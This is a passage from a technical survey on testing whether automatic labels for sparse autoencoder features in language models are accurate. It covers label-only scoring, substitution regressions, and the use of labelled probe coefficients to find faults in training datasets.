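The weak activations account for about 87% of this difference, or about 95% if we binarise the feature so that any activation counts as 1. The probe would give the feature a positive coefficient mainly because the feature responds to conflict. But "nuclear weapons" would also seem a sensible reason to classify an article as World news, so the coefficient would give nobody a reason to question the label.

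Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also found labels that did not fit some of the strong activations. They examined SAE features from Llama 3.1 that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", apparently because it responded to the letters "coff". A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also strongly active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. A third, whose label was about Morocco, responded to words containing "mor".

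Other features matched their labels well. One from layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. In a small test, its activation rose steadily as sentences became more closely related to coffee. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the study doesn't measure how common bad labels are.

Whether a wrong label seems plausible can depend on the dataset. The two coffee features would be hard to tell apart in a probe trained to recognise café reviews, because such reviews rarely mention coffins. Both could have large positive coefficients, and their labels could seem equally good. On a collection of obituaries, the layer-29 feature might help recognise descriptions of funerals, and a large coefficient on "references to coffee" would look strange.

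### The same meaning in another language or script

The living-room feature's label is faulty in a subtler way, because it describes living rooms and parlours but doesn't mention English. The feature did much worse on French translations than on English text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested translations of "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any of them.

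No probe trained only on English sentences could have revealed this omission. The labels "living rooms" and "living rooms in English" imply the same activations on every English sentence, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The coefficients can't help us choose between any two labels that imply the same activations throughout the dataset.

The French test also showed that expectations based on labels can be unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight living-room features by how relevant their labels seemed to the task. It put the living-room label first and a label about laboratory equipment last. On the French sentences, the laboratory feature had the highest AUC, just ahead of the living-room feature. The AUCs of the other seven features roughly followed o1's ranking. The researchers suggest that either the labels need more work or the test set has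 some irrelevant property that the laboratory feature detects.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studied the problem more systematically. Serbian was a useful test case because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. Karne ran all the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token.

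To find features that respond to meaning, Karne selected those that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Their labels, from Neuronpedia, also had to describe a topic or meaning and not a language or form of writing. Karne then counted how often a selected feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
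|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences roughly four times as often as English paraphrases. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian versions of a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Layer 53 is also where Haldar and colleagues found the most features linked to the coherence of summaries, so a researcher might well choose it for a probe.

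The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to Karne choosing features that had already been active on English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which makes those languages look better. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. In the later layers, features missed the Cyrillic version more often than the Latin one, even though the words were identical. Karne suspects that the model saw less Cyrillic Serbian in training, which would fit the rarity of Serbian on the web, but the experiment couldn't test this.

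Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same results, as did an analysis that included features whose labels were about language or form. The misses therefore seem to come from the features rather than from one labelling model's errors. When Karne checked a sample of the features that had missed sentences, most of the labels were accurate for the passages with the strongest activations but left out how narrow the features were. A missed sentence doesn't mean that the language model failed to understand it, because a more general feature may have been active instead.

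A probe trained on English reviews would keep the same coefficient for "praise" when applied to Serbian reviews. If the feature were inactive on a third of the Serbian reviews that contain praise, it would add nothing to the probe's output for those reviews, and the coefficients would not show the problem.

### Names for image features

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied the whole procedure, from automatic labels to linear probes, to images. They trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors, so a photograph of a bridge and the word "bridge" should have similar vectors. They named each feature after whichever of 20,000 common English words had the vector closest to the feature's direction. They then trained L1-penalised probes on the named features for four image-classification tasks.

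With one version of CLIP, the probe classified 53.5% of images correctly on Places365, a dataset of scenes, compared with 53.4% for a probe on CLIP's raw activations. On ImageNet, a collection of images of objects and animals, it scored 72.9%, compared with 73.3% for the raw activations. The features that contributed most to each prediction usually had sensible names. The probe recognised a glacier partly from "alps" and "everest", and a junkyard mainly from "corrosion". Another junkyard prediction depended partly on a feature named "toaster", which Rao and colleagues attributed to the corroded surfaces in the picture. They may be right, but they could have explained "kettle" or "anchor" in a similar way.

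One of their experiments comes close to swapping labels in practice. Two features had the label "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two terms to the vocabulary, the features got the more precise labels. When they removed the word "bridge", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. Changing the vocabulary doesn't change the activations, so a probe would have had the same coefficients and accuracy with any of these labels.

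Rao and colleagues also asked people to judge the names. They sampled features whose directions had high, moderate or low similarity to the vectors of their names. When the similarity was lower, the images that most activated a feature less often had a recognisable theme. Some features had a clear theme but an inaccurate name. A probe's coefficients don't depend on this similarity, so a badly named feature can still have one of the largest coefficients.

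A test in which the researchers changed the probe by hand gives stronger evidence for the names. They trained a probe to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On new photographs, where the backgrounds could be misleading, its accuracy was 82.8%. It rose to 89.4% when they kept only the features related to birds, and fell to 60.8% when they removed those features. If they chose the features by name, as the method intends, the names must have been good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, because shuffled names would probably have ruined the result. This distinction is easier, though, than the one between an arch bridge and a suspension bridge.

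Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original study in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* and confirmed its main ideas, but not to the extent originally reported. Many active features seemed not to match their names, so explanations based on those names could misrepresent what the classifier had used. The naming method may be partly responsible, because it uses a feature's direction in the decoder, whereas the encoder determines which images activate the feature.

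The reproduction also had less data. Byrman and colleagues note in their code's instructions that only about 68% of the links to the original SAE training images still worked in February 2025, and they used one in ten of the Places365 files. Some of the mismatches could therefore be due to a weaker SAE.

Byrman and colleagues proposed changing the features to suit the names. They trained the SAE further with an extra term that pushed each feature's direction towards the vector of its name. In a user study, people found the new features easier to interpret, a statistically significant difference, but the classifier became slightly less accurate. With the strongest push, the average cosine similarity between features and names was about 1, so each feature's direction was almost the same as the vector of a word. They got the best results with a much weaker push, which gave an average similarity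 of about 0.54.

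## How can the label itself be tested?

Shuffling the labels would leave a probe's coefficients unchanged, so testing a label requires a result that depends on the label's wording. In the label-only test, a judge reads the label and tries to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In substitution, a language model marks which texts fit the label, and those marks replace the feature's activations in the probe. Some researchers go further and define the feature by a written description, so there is no separate feature that the description could fail to match.

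### Picking texts from the label alone

A judge might receive the label "praise" and twelve sentences from film reviews in random order, six of which activate the feature. If the judge picks five of the active sentences and one inactive one, it has classified 10 of 12 correctly.

Accuracy is a poor score when the two groups are very unequal. If a feature is active on 1% of sentences, a judge that always answers "inactive" is 99% accurate without reading the label. The Matthews correlation doesn't reward this. Write TP for the number of active texts that the judge picks, FN for the active texts it misses, FP for the inactive texts it picks and TN for the inactive texts it leaves out. Then

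$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. In the example, the correlation is (5 × 5 − 1 × 1)/√(6 × 6 × 6 × 6) = 24/36, or about 0.67. If the judge had picked four active sentences and no inactive ones, it would still have classified 10 of the 12 sentences correctly, but the correlation would be 0.71.

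Many studies use the F1 score instead, which doesn't count the inactive texts that the judge correctly leaves out, so vague labels can still score well. For the label "text", a judge would pick all twelve sentences, giving an F1 score of 0.67, while the Matthews correlation would be counted as 0. A label that fits all six active sentences and five of the six inactive ones has an F1 score of 0.71 but a Matthews correlation of 0.30.

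### Labels for clinical trials

Shen used the label-only test to decide which features could enter a probe. Shen split 20,000 passages from the eligibility criteria of 1,791 clinical trials into two halves by trial. For each feature that was active on enough passages, Shen gave a language model six passages from the first half on which the feature was active and six on which it was not, and the model proposed two labels. In a separate call that included neither the activations nor the earlier passages, the same model used each label to pick the active passages out of twelve from the second half. Shen kept the label with the higher Matthews correlation and accepted it if the correlation was at least 0.7.

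About one in six features passed. With twelve passages, the threshold allows one error, or two of the same kind. The judge made no errors with 181 of the 1,772 accepted labels, one error with 587 and two with 1,004, so more than half passed with the lowest passing score.

Shen allowed only features with accepted labels into the L1-penalised probes for trial outcomes and, for most tasks, also excluded 172 features whose labels described the trial registry's formatting. The label-only test ignores whether a label suits the task, so unlike the keyword filter that Feldman and colleagues used, it doesn't make a list of coefficients look more sensible than it should. The language model deepseek-v4-flash's balanced accuracy on five forecasting tasks rose by 9.6 to 12.0 points when Shen gave it the probes' findings.

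With only twelve passages, luck can strongly affect whether a label passes. If a label is worthless and the judge guesses at random, the label passes about 1% of the time. A mediocre label that lets the judge classify three in four passages correctly passes about 26% of the time, and the better of two such labels could pass up to 46% of the time. Shen chose between the two labels using the same twelve passages as for the final score, which favours labels that did well by luck.

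A later test avoided this problem. A language model used one set of trial protocols to write new labels for the 162 features with nonzero coefficients in the trial-completion probe. Shen used a second set to choose between the labels, and a judge used the chosen label to classify ten active and ten inactive passages from a third set. All 162 features had passed the first test, but only 46% passed this one.

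The active passages in that test were those with the strongest activations. In a harder version, their activations ranged evenly from weak to strong, and only 25% of the features passed. The harder version is more relevant to this probe, which counts a feature as present if it is among the 24 most active features on any of a protocol's first 512 tokens, however weak its activation. For example, the label "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" passed the original test, but in the rectal cancer trial mentioned earlier, its feature was most active on the words "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity". That feature has one of the ten largest coefficients in the probe.

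### Neurons and random directions

Shen repeated the procedure with the model's neurons and with 65,536 random directions that had received no training. These are the results for trial completion:

| Inputs to the probe | Balanced accuracy | Labels that pass | Labels that pass the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 64.8% | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 56.9% | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 62.9% | 20% | 4% |

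The probe on random directions was nearly as accurate as the one on SAE features, and the difference of 1.8 points could be due to chance. But the share of random directions with a passing label was less than half the share of SAE features with one. A probe can therefore be accurate even when most of its inputs can't be described well.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the SAE's advantage. The SAE features had to pass a label-only test to enter the probe, while the neurons and random directions did not. Among SAE features not filtered this way, only 16% passed the first test, though that test was too different for the figure to be directly comparable with those in the table.

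Another of Shen's experiments didn't give the SAE this advantage. Experts had annotated the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. This is better evidence that SAE training helps produce features that people can describe.

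Shen also tried a form of generation scoring, but it was uninformative. Neurons and random directions were active on almost any text, so 36% to 66% of the passages that a language model wrote for one feature's label strongly activated a different feature. For SAE features, the figure was 2% to 4%. Any label test can be checked by rerunning it with the labels swapped and confirming that the scores fall sharply.

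### Vague labels and easy comparisons

A label that is too broad can also pass because the inactive texts are too easy to rule out. Suppose a feature activates only on praise for acting, in 1% of sentences, but its label is "praise", which fits 10%. Six random inactive sentences will rarely include more than two with praise. Even with a perfect judge, the label would reach a Matthews correlation of 0.7 about 99% of the time, although nine in ten sentences that fit it don't activate the feature.

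A better test would include inactive sentences that resemble the active ones, such as praise for the music or the script. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a second feature. The label "words beginning with 'sta'" would do well against random passages because few of them contain "state". An expert noticed the exception only when comparing the two features side by side.

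A label should also be tested on texts from the dataset that the probe uses. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE features to find differences between groups of texts, such as survey answers. Carlson warns that ready-made labels are usually poor on kinds of data that the SAE wasn't trained on. For example, an experiment might give some participants a piece of information and find that a feature labelled "mentions of politics" is active more often in their answers than in other participants'. This shows that the information made people talk about politics only if the label is right for those answers. Carlson therefore has a language model write labels from the dataset, then uses held-out texts to estimate how good each label is.

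Such estimates need more than a dozen texts. If a judge classifies 10 of 12 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 52% to 98%. With 100 correct out of 120, it runs from about 75% to 90%.

### Bad labels or bad features?

When no label for a feature passes, the labelling model may have missed the pattern, or there may be no pattern to find. Kim and colleagues built a visual tool, DECODE, to tell these cases apart, and applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, DECODE shows 20 passages that activate it, labels from three language models, and several label-only scores.

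Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool. They placed 88, 85 and 106 features in final categories by hand, and classifiers trained on their decisions sorted the rest. These are the ranges across the three experts:

| Category | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Labels describe the feature well | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in the activations | 43–46% |
| Labels miss a pattern in spelling or context | 5–9% |
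| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

If these figures are roughly right, a better labelling model would fix few of the failures, and the larger problem is the SAE. The exact percentages are unreliable, though. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and classifiers' decisions with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The average F1 score across the categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifiers. The experts' decisions support the main finding, because they judged a feature incoherent 61 times and judged that a label had missed a pattern 20 times. But the tool had often steered them towards ambiguous features, so these weren't a random sample.

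Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by automatic scores alone. This method counted 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well explained. The cut-off was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so a stricter cut-off might have accepted fewer.

People can be misled by labels too. One expert read the labels before the passages and later reversed three decisions in the labels' favour. In one case, the labelling models had produced the same label, "missing". The expert at first found few passages that fitted it, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and recommend that people study the passages before reading any label.

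### Replacing activations with marks

A label can describe a feature's activations fairly well but leave out the part that predicts the target. Substitution is a way to detect this. A language model reads each held-out text and marks it 1 if it fits the label of feature j and 0 if it doesn't. We then fit a new regression on these marks, m_j, in place of the activations:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b'+\sum_j v_j m_j$$

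The new coefficients depend on the labels, unlike the original ones. If someone swapped the labels "praise" and "names of French towns", the praise feature would have the marks for French towns, and its new coefficient would probably be close to zero.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use substitution in a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for patterns in texts that predict some outcome. It works as follows:

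1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a small SAE learns features from these lists. For restaurant reviews, the SAE had 1,024 features, with 32 active per review. Each text has only one list, so no pooling is necessary.
2. An L1-penalised regression predicts the target from the features. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features have nonzero coefficients.
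3. For each of these features, GPT-4o compares ten texts with strong activations to ten with weak ones and writes a label for what only the first group has in common. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the label with the highest F1 score on a sample of 200 texts.
4. To evaluate the labels, GPT-4o-mini marks the held-out texts for each one, and a new regression predicts the target from the marks.

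Movva and colleagues applied the method to three targets: the star ratings of restaurants on Yelp, the party of speakers in the US Congress, and which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. For each target, 15 of the 20 labels had a statistically significant coefficient in the final regression, after a correction for testing 20 labels at once. The total was 45 of 60, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. For example, restaurant reviews marked as mentioning food poisoning had ratings 2.3 stars lower on average than the rest.

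The researchers also measured how much predictive power the regression lost when GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no marks replaced the activations of the 20 features. It lost none for the speeches in Congress, but for the restaurant reviews, R² (the share of the variation in ratings that the regression accounts for) fell by 0.06. This may be because the labels were imperfect, because GPT-4o-mini applied them badly, or because yes-or-no marks were too crude to replace activations that vary in strength. Researchers could check the last possibility by binarising the activations and seeing whether R² falls by as much.

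Another experiment by Movva and colleagues shows how much a label's wording matters. For each of 20 features from the restaurant reviews, they generated ten labels and compared the ones with the highest and lowest F1 scores. Marks based on the best labels gave an R² of 0.76, and marks based on the worst gave 0.61. For one feature, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" had an R² of 0.10 on its own, while a vaguer label about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem or complaint had an R² of 0.003.

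### Why coefficients survive or vanish

Suppose a feature is active on 10% of reviews. Of these, 80% are positive, compared with 45% of the rest, so the gap is 0.35. How large will the gap be for the marks? Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can change. If S_z is the size of the gap for the feature and S_m for the marks, then

$$|S_m-S_z|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min\left(P(m=0),\,P(z=0)\right)}$$

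Precision is the share of marked reviews that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating reviews that have a mark. The denominator is the share of reviews without a mark or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller. If the marks also cover 10% of reviews, and precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the gap for the marks must be between 0.24 and 0.46. A label that closely matches a predictive feature is therefore predictive itself.

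The same formula applies when the predictive power vanishes. If the gap for the marks is only 0.05, it has changed by 0.30, so precision or recall can be at most 0.73. The marks and the activations must differ on many reviews, because either the label is wrong or the judge applied it badly.

This reasoning applies to one feature at a time. In a regression with 20 labels, a coefficient can also drop to near zero because the labels overlap. Six of the 15 significant labels for restaurant reviews are about staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". If the language model had marked every review the same way for both labels, the regression couldn't have separated their effects, even if the underlying features responded to different complaints. So it is worth testing each label alone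 as well as in the full regression.

A coefficient that remains after substitution is harder to interpret than one that disappears. It shows that the concept in the label predicts the target, but the feature may respond to something else. For example, if the exclamation-mark feature were wrongly labelled "praise", marks for praise would predict positive reviews very well, probably better than the exclamation marks did. The wrong label would then pass with a larger coefficient than before. Substitution is strong evidence for a label only if the marks also agree with the activations, which the label-only test measures.

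We can put both the marks and the activations into one regression. If the label captures everything that made the feature predictive, the coefficient on the activations should fall to about zero. For the exclamation-mark feature, it would probably stay positive, because enthusiastic punctuation would still help predict the verdict after accounting for praise. A remaining coefficient could also come from the strength of the activations or from errors in the marks, so it is a reason to check the texts where the marks and activations disagree.

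A label that correctly names a predictive concept can still suggest a false explanation. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of politicians who talk about national parks. Talking about parks helps predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, although national parks aren't themselves a partisan issue.

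### Features defined by their descriptions

In substitution, researchers describe a feature and then replace it with the description. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, start with descriptions rather than SAE features. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no features for a task and marks every text for each of them, and a logistic regression learns the coefficients. The researchers then show Haiku which texts the classifier got wrong and which features were useful, and it proposes a new set. They keep the new set if it predicts better in cross-validation, and they repeat this cycle 15 times.

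For news topics, sports terminology had the largest coefficients (0.85 on average across the four topics, ignoring signs), followed by financial terms (0.62) and company names (0.58). References to entertainment averaged only 0.08. The classifier was 81.3% accurate, compared with 80.0% for a bag of words and 89.7% when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the topic directly. On a harder task with seven emotions, the classifier using the described features did slightly better than the model choosing directly (41.0% against 38.7%). With only 500 texts per dataset, differences of one or two points mean little.

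These descriptions can't be wrong in the way an SAE label can, because the marks are all they describe. But the coefficients are then no longer evidence about features inside a language model. The method also needs many more model calls than an SAE does. Movva and colleagues estimated that, for 200,000 restaurant reviews, either of two methods that mark every training text would cost over $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs.

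Labelling errors remain, however, as errors in the marks. One of the emotion features is "Contains negation followed by positive words indicating sarcasm: not great, not nice". The sentence "The film was not great" contains such words but probably isn't sarcastic. If the model marks sentences like this as having the feature, the coefficient reflects plain complaints as well as sarcasm, and a reader who trusts the description will misinterpret the coefficient.

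Random errors usually make a coefficient smaller, but errors related to the target can go unnoticed. Suppose 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones contain praise, and a judge misses a fifth of the praise and marks some reviews that contain none.

| Reviews without praise that the judge marks | Positive reviews marked | Negative reviews marked | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and it misses no praise | 60% | 20% | 1.79 |
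| 10% of both kinds | 52% | 24% | 1.23 |
| 30% of positive, 5% of negative | 60% | 20% | 1.79 |

In the last row, the judge was influenced by the general tone of each review. A fifth of its marks are wrong, but the coefficient is the same as with perfect marks. Tone is more likely to influence the judge when the label is vague. One of the methods Movva and colleagues compared against their own produced the label "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which alone had an R² of 0.67. As they point out, such a label nearly restates the task. A language model that marks reviews for it is already predicting the rating, so the label will pass the substitution test without explaining anything.

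Butler and colleagues recommend checking the marks separately from the classifier's accuracy. They also instruct the model to write features that depend on specific words, phrases or names and don't require subjective judgement. In their dataset of credit records, many features are numerical thresholds, so a simple program could calculate the correct marks. For reviews, people would have to mark a sample without seeing the ratings, then compare the judge's error rates on positive and negative reviews. For the last row of the table, this comparison would show that, among reviews without praise, the judge wrongly marks praise as present six times as often in positive reviews as in negative ones.

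## What can the coefficients reveal about the training data?

If a film-review dataset took its positive reviews from a magazine's website and its negative ones from an online forum, the magazine reviews might all still end with the site's invitation to subscribe. A probe trained on this dataset would probably give a large positive coefficient to a feature labelled "subscription offers". The label would be right and the coefficient would describe the data accurately, but the probe might do badly on reviews from other sources.

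So an odd label near the top of a list can point to a fault in the dataset, as well as to a wrong label or a suppressor. Labelled coefficients have had their clearest successes in finding such faults, partly because anyone can confirm the findings by opening the dataset and looking for subscription offers.

### Academic formatting in harmful prompts

Bricken and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. One feature often had a large negative coefficient, so its activity pushed the probe towards "harmless". This feature was active on instructions about academic formatting, which looked suspicious because the format of an answer has little to do with whether a request is dangerous.

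In the first three synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless. The probe's training data resembled the first of these datasets, so the probe had learned a real pattern, but that pattern came from how the prompts were produced.

The researchers then set the feature to zero and retrained the probe. Its performance fell on every synthetic dataset except the fourth and fifth, and hardly changed on the "human" test set. The fall doesn't necessarily show that the feature was worth keeping, because a probe that exploits a fault in its training data will score better on a test set with the same fault. The result on "human" is more informative, because it suggests that the feature didn't help there.

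Text that activates the feature also misled the classifier trained on raw activations, which had evidently learned the same shortcut.

Bricken and colleagues think features are especially useful for finding such correlations. Neurons are less specific, and word counts can miss a pattern that people express in many different words. They also looked at the prompts that activated the most important features, so they didn't have to trust a label.

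### Punctuation, length and wrong answers

Kantamneni and colleagues used single-feature probes to find similar faults. One of their datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The probe used only the last token of each text, so the researchers looked at how the texts ended. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. If the spaces were left over from copying or cutting the texts, deleting them would remove this clue.

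The automatic label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would not have led anyone to this discovery. A reader might have concluded from it that ChatGPT quotes more figures than people do.

Another feature, whose label was about mathematical and programming notation, separated each of three AG News topics from other articles with an AUC of about 0.99. One feature could hardly recognise all three topics by their content. The same feature had an AUC of 1.0 on another dataset, where the task was to identify short passages, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was classifying the news articles by length. The articles on each topic must therefore have differed in length from those they were compared with, perhaps because of how they were prepared. Checking a feature's results on unrelated tasks is an easy way to find this kind of fault.

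A third feature helped reveal wrong targets in CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, each marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. When the researchers read the sentences that activated it despite having the target "grammatical", they found that many were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

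GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judged 1,000 random CoLA sentences to provide an estimate of how many targets were wrong. Their majority verdict disagreed with the target for 25% of the sentences. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the targets.

The higher figure is probably an overestimate. One of the five sentences that activated the feature most strongly despite a "grammatical" target was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". The language models classified it as ungrammatical, but it is correct English with an old-fashioned word order. If the models classify unusual sentences as ungrammatical, they will count some correct targets as errors.

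Kantamneni and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the original targets: a single feature, a probe on 128 features and a probe on raw activations. Tested against the majority verdicts, all three were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences where the verdict contradicted the target, the single feature did best and the raw-activation probe did worst. A classifier with thousands of coefficients can learn some of the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, which a classifier with one feature mostly cannot. But because the overall accuracies were similar, the single feature must have done worse than the other two on the sentences where the verdict and the target agreed.

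### Is an SAE necessary?

Kantamneni and colleagues later made the same discoveries with a raw-activation probe. They listed the CoLA sentences labelled "grammatical" that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical, and most of these labels were wrong too. "An example of these substances be tobacco" was near the top of both lists. For the AI texts, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were mainly on punctuation.

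This objection is strong for CoLA, since any reasonable classifier's disagreement with a target is a reason to check that target. It is weaker for the punctuation, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. If a raw-activation probe had used punctuation together with several real signs of AI writing, the fault might have been less obvious from its highest-scoring tokens.

A raw-activation probe also needs a target. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labelled features to search datasets for suspicious patterns without one. They recorded which features were active in each text and looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

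$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where p(i) is the share of texts with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both features. It is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose one feature is active in 10% of texts, another in 5%, and both in 4%. They occur together eight times as often as independent features would, and the measure is 2.08/3.22, or about 0.65.

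Most of the strongly linked pairs are uninteresting, such as "dogs" and "pets", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings. This step depends on the labels being right. If the "dogs" feature were mislabelled "tax law", its link with "pets" would look like a discovery.

As a test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the patterns, but a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

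They then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, a language model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts were linked to features for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model that wrote the training answers had been told to include it.

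The researchers tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. Tulu 3 was especially likely to use the phrase on problems with several parts and a named character, including some coding questions. A language model that searched the same data for correlations had missed this one.

### Removing features by label

If a feature's label shows that it is irrelevant to the task, the obvious remedy is to remove the feature and retrain the probe. This worked well for photographs of land and water birds, where the labels distinguished features of the birds from features of their backgrounds. Kantamneni and colleagues had mixed results with text.

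They used three tasks on which probes did much worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. The first was detecting "living room", tested on French sentences. The second was deciding whether a sentence answers a question, tested on a harder set. The third was recognising politicians among historical figures, tested with altered names or cartoon characters. For each task, they had o1 rank eight features by their labels, which produced the living-room ranking described earlier. They told o1 how the test texts would differ so that it could give a low rank to features that might mislead the probe. They then trained probes on the top feature, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

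Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for the question task, but it didn't help for the politicians task. The paper's main text describes a change of 0.077 on that task as an increase, but the appendix shows it as the one task that didn't improve, and the paper's explanation that the task needs all eight features makes sense only if the AUC fell.

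Even when pruning helped, it recovered little of what the probes had lost. The living-room feature did badly on French, so pruning the other features could not have solved the problem. Pruning by label also removed the laboratory-equipment feature first, although it was the best of the eight on French.

### Formatting as a genuine clue

Dugan and colleagues look for some of the kinds of cue that Kantamneni and colleagues considered faults. Dugan's group wants users of AI-text detectors, such as teachers and editors, to be able to see what a classification is based on. To decide which features were readable enough for their detector, they had a judge use each feature's label to estimate how strongly each of 50 texts activated it.

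One of their datasets contains reviews of scientific papers, written by people or by language models. Every classifier they trained on it was almost perfect, including one that mostly counted things like punctuation marks and parts of speech. This made the researchers suspect that the dataset was too easy, so they examined the features that affected the detector's output most. These are four of them, with the number of reviews in which each was active:

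| Label (shortened) | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| the word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

The double colons may reflect only a template that one model used for its reviews. "Thorough" and "I" look more like differences in style. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably call many of these features spurious. But they argue that if AI-written text has the same formatting quirk in many contexts, there is a good case for using that quirk to detect it. They want the people responsible for a detector to decide feature by feature.

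Another reason to doubt the last row is that it shows implausibly few AI reviews containing a parenthesis followed by a full stop. The researchers had already trained the model behind these features to detect AI text, so this feature may respond to the punctuation mainly when the rest of the review seems human. A simple text search could check this. Dugan and colleagues did something similar by converting a sample of labels into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest also matched text where the feature was inactive.

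They also had a language model rewrite texts to remove only what a feature's label described. If the labels and coefficients were right, removing the more important features should have changed the detector's output more. The rank correlation between a feature's importance and the change in output was 0.69 to 0.81 for the paper reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a more varied collection of texts. These results support many of the labels, but they can't show whether the cues would work on another dataset.

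Tests on texts from other sources can show whether a detector's cues are useful beyond its training data. On the varied collection, an ordinary neural detector had an AUC of 0.998 on texts like its training data, but only 0.856 on a test set from different sources. The AUC of one probe on readable features fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.953, so many of its cues must have been useful beyond the training data. That probe used an SAE that the researchers had trained further on texts from the collection. With a ready-made SAE, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.882. When the detector with the ready-made SAE was not restricted to readable features, its most important features included HTML code and software licences, which are better evidence of where a text came from than of who wrote it.

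### Comparing texts within groups

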